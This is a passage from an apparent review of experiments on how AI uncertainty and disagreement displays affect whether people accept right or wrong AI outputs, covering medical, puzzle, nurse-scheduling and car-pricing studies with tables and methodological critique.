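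For yes-or-no decisions, a simple formula shows why accuracy can also mislead. Let a be the share of AI outputs that are right, R the share of right outputs that people accept and W the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then

$$aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

Suppose a new display makes people accept all outputs more readily, so that R (the share of right outputs they accept) and W (the share of wrong outputs they accept) both rise by ten percentage points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by five points, although people are no better at spotting errors. If the AI is right half the time, the share of correct decisions stays the same. The acceptance gap, R − W, is a better measure of whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

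### Experiments with confidence displays

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. They recruited 192 US graduates without medical jobs, and each judged a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. They saw one of four displays:

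- **No uncertainty:** only the answer.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score.
- **Words:** red shading behind each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
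|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by almost the same amount. Because half the answers were wrong, the accuracy gained by accepting more right answers and the accuracy lost by accepting more wrong ones cancelled out. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

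Participants who saw the reasoning diagram checked outside sources less often. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without uncertainty scores. They also clicked fewer links, but the size of that drop is unclear. Villavicencio and colleagues report that the diagram group's link-click rate was 31.8% overall, but 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, and these figures can't all describe the same measure. The diagram group searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). Even so, its accuracy was no higher.

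Participants who saw scores for the whole answer or for the reasoning steps were less confident in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence fell from 4.25 without scores to 4.09 and 3.96, respectively. This drop may have been appropriate, because participants were right only about two-thirds of the time.

The displays differed in how they calculated uncertainty as well as in their level of detail, and only the diagram added arguments against the answer. The questions also included a balanced range of high and low uncertainty. If right and wrong answers each had this balance, the scores could not have helped anyone tell them apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to such displays than of how much an accurate signal could help them.

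Poelitz and colleagues came closer to testing that. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked what they would do after each of the AI's moves. Most groups couldn't see the board, so they had to rely on the AI's message. For one group, the researchers used the correct solutions to add phrases of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they added the same phrases whenever GPT-4.1's reported probabilities were spread widely over the pieces.

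| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, with doubt only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

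People given perfectly aimed warnings caught errors about as well as those who could see the board. The acceptance gap was larger with the description alone than with warnings based on the model's own uncertainty, so those warnings seem to have done more harm than good. On the moves in this study, GPT-4.1's reported probabilities separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). The study therefore compares a perfect signal with a useless one, and most real signals lie somewhere between them. Participants also only stated what they would do, without playing on and seeing the results.

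The precise description had a large effect although it expressed no uncertainty. It let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had in mind. When a user knows what the right result should look like, a clear description of the output may help more than a weak uncertainty signal.

Some evidence also favours confidence scores. In the diabetes experiment, Chen and colleagues found that answers became significantly more accurate among people who saw the AI's confidence level. But that group had only 18 people, and they were considering each question for the third time.

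### When users misread the display

A display can also fail because users don't understand it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent. One version showed the forecast only as a line. Another added a band showing the range of likely values and a note that a wider band means a less certain forecast.

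The staff reliably found the days that needed action, with an F1 score of at least 0.94 in every version. F1 combines the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of correct days that were chosen, and 1 is perfect. When they had to find the days with the most or least uncertainty, F1 dropped to between 0.28 and 0.50. Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. Suppose Monday's forecast is 10 nurses with a band from 9 to 11, and Tuesday's is 7 with a band from 4 to 10. Tuesday is much less certain, but someone looking for the highest point would choose Monday.

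Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band appeared. It rose to 4.44 in a third version that also showed how well past forecasts had done, but everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain part of the recovery. Confidence was not significantly related to performance in any version.

Even participants who broadly understood the bands questioned how to use them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A warning such as "absences uncertain on Tuesday, consider a reserve nurse" would at least suggest an action. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tests whether people can read them but not whether real forecast uncertainty would improve a schedule.

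### Experiments with distance and disagreement

Chiang and Yin tested warnings about unfamiliar inputs in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). They found that people relied on a model more for inputs unlike its training data than for familiar ones. Making people aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced over-reliance. Showing them charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help. A general caution may therefore work better than a display that leaves users to judge how unfamiliar a case is.

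egRUE, the reconstruction-error method of Wang and colleagues, is partly a distance signal. The researchers showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and its uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

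This test can't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance, though the conclusion may be true. Half of the 30 responses concerned wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score, so an expert who trusted the score would have accepted them. The test also had no group without scores, and experts might have agreed with the predictions even more often without them.

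After giving their opinion, the experts saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four cases, experts became more confident because the highlighted parts matched their own doubts. Seeing their doubts confirmed can therefore make experts more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

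These results establish very little. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would be about 25 to 58%. The responses came from only five people and six images, so the uncertainty is larger than that. A single expert who accepted all six wrong predictions would account for half of the 12 agreements. The explanations also always came second, so some experts might have changed their minds after any second look.

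Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied something close to model disagreement. They asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgement, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined judgement was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate judgements agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the combined judgement was right.

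| Separate judgements | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 | 62.5% |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 | 66.3% |
| Disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 | 63.2% |
| Disagree, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 | 63.7% |

People treated visible agreement between two judgements as confirmation, although both came from the same model, which could repeat the same mistake. They made more correct decisions, but only because they followed an AI that was usually right, and they caught fewer of its errors. With an AI that was right half the time, the same behaviour would have lowered the share of correct decisions from 54.2% to 52.5%.

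Showing participants the disagreement had almost no effect. They were right to ignore it, because it didn't predict errors in this experiment, but they couldn't have known that. The experiment can't show whether they would also ignore disagreement that does predict errors, as disagreement between models from different developers often does.

Some participants also saw written explanations, which raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, again without clearly improving participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Even the group that saw both the separate judgements and the explanations decided correctly only 66.9% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice would have been correct 75% of the time. Across all groups, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so rejecting advice caused more than twice as many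 errors as it prevented.

None of these experiments showed people the model's accuracy on similar cases, its flip rate, or the smallest change that would reverse an output, so the results for confidence displays may not apply to those signals. The message "This answer changed in four of ten rewordings" reports the result of a test that users can repeat, whereas a confidence score of 60% gives them nothing to check. But the message might also alarm people about harmless changes in wording.

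A fair test would need cases where the signal is known to track error. One group would see the real signal, another would see no signal, and a third would see the real values shuffled at random between cases. If the real and shuffled signals had the same effect, people would be reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content.

### Why an informative signal may not help

A signal can identify the model's likely errors without helping a user who finds the same cases difficult. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 140 of the 200 unstable outputs were right. Suppose a user accepts the 800 stable outputs and decides the other 200 independently. If the user gets 60% of those right, the total falls from 900 correct decisions to 880. At 85%, it rises to 930. The signal helps only if the user is right on more than 70% of those 200 cases.

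Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, apparently because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. When people and the AI struggle with the same cases, a warning should send the case to someone with more expertise or prompt the user to look for new information.

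Users may also read detail as a sign of competence. Most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, so shading the uncertain ones can leave a false answer looking mostly reliable. This might explain why word-level marks increased agreement in the medical experiment, though Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues tracked where participants looked as they reviewed six suggested changes to a schedule. When the tool gave a reason for each suggestion, the share of time they spent looking at the schedule fell from a median of 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 19% to 24%. They accepted about 4.5 suggestions with or without reasons. The reasons were as brief as "reduction of overstaffing", which a planner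 could have verified only by looking at the schedule.

Other users respond to warnings by trusting the AI less even when it is right. Mishra and colleagues cite a study of second opinions in which people relied on the AI less when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. In the puzzle experiment, warnings based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves by 18.5 percentage points and of wrong moves by only 6.9, compared with the description alone. Even a flag that tracks error could have the same effect if it often gives false alarms. The wording of a warning can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but ..." made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but ..." was less effective.

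People may need to see outcomes before they can judge how useful a signal is. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work Poelitz and colleagues also describe, found that people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the model's stated confidence. The participants who judged used cars never learned which of their decisions were right, so they could not discover that agreement between the photographs and the specifications was uninformative.
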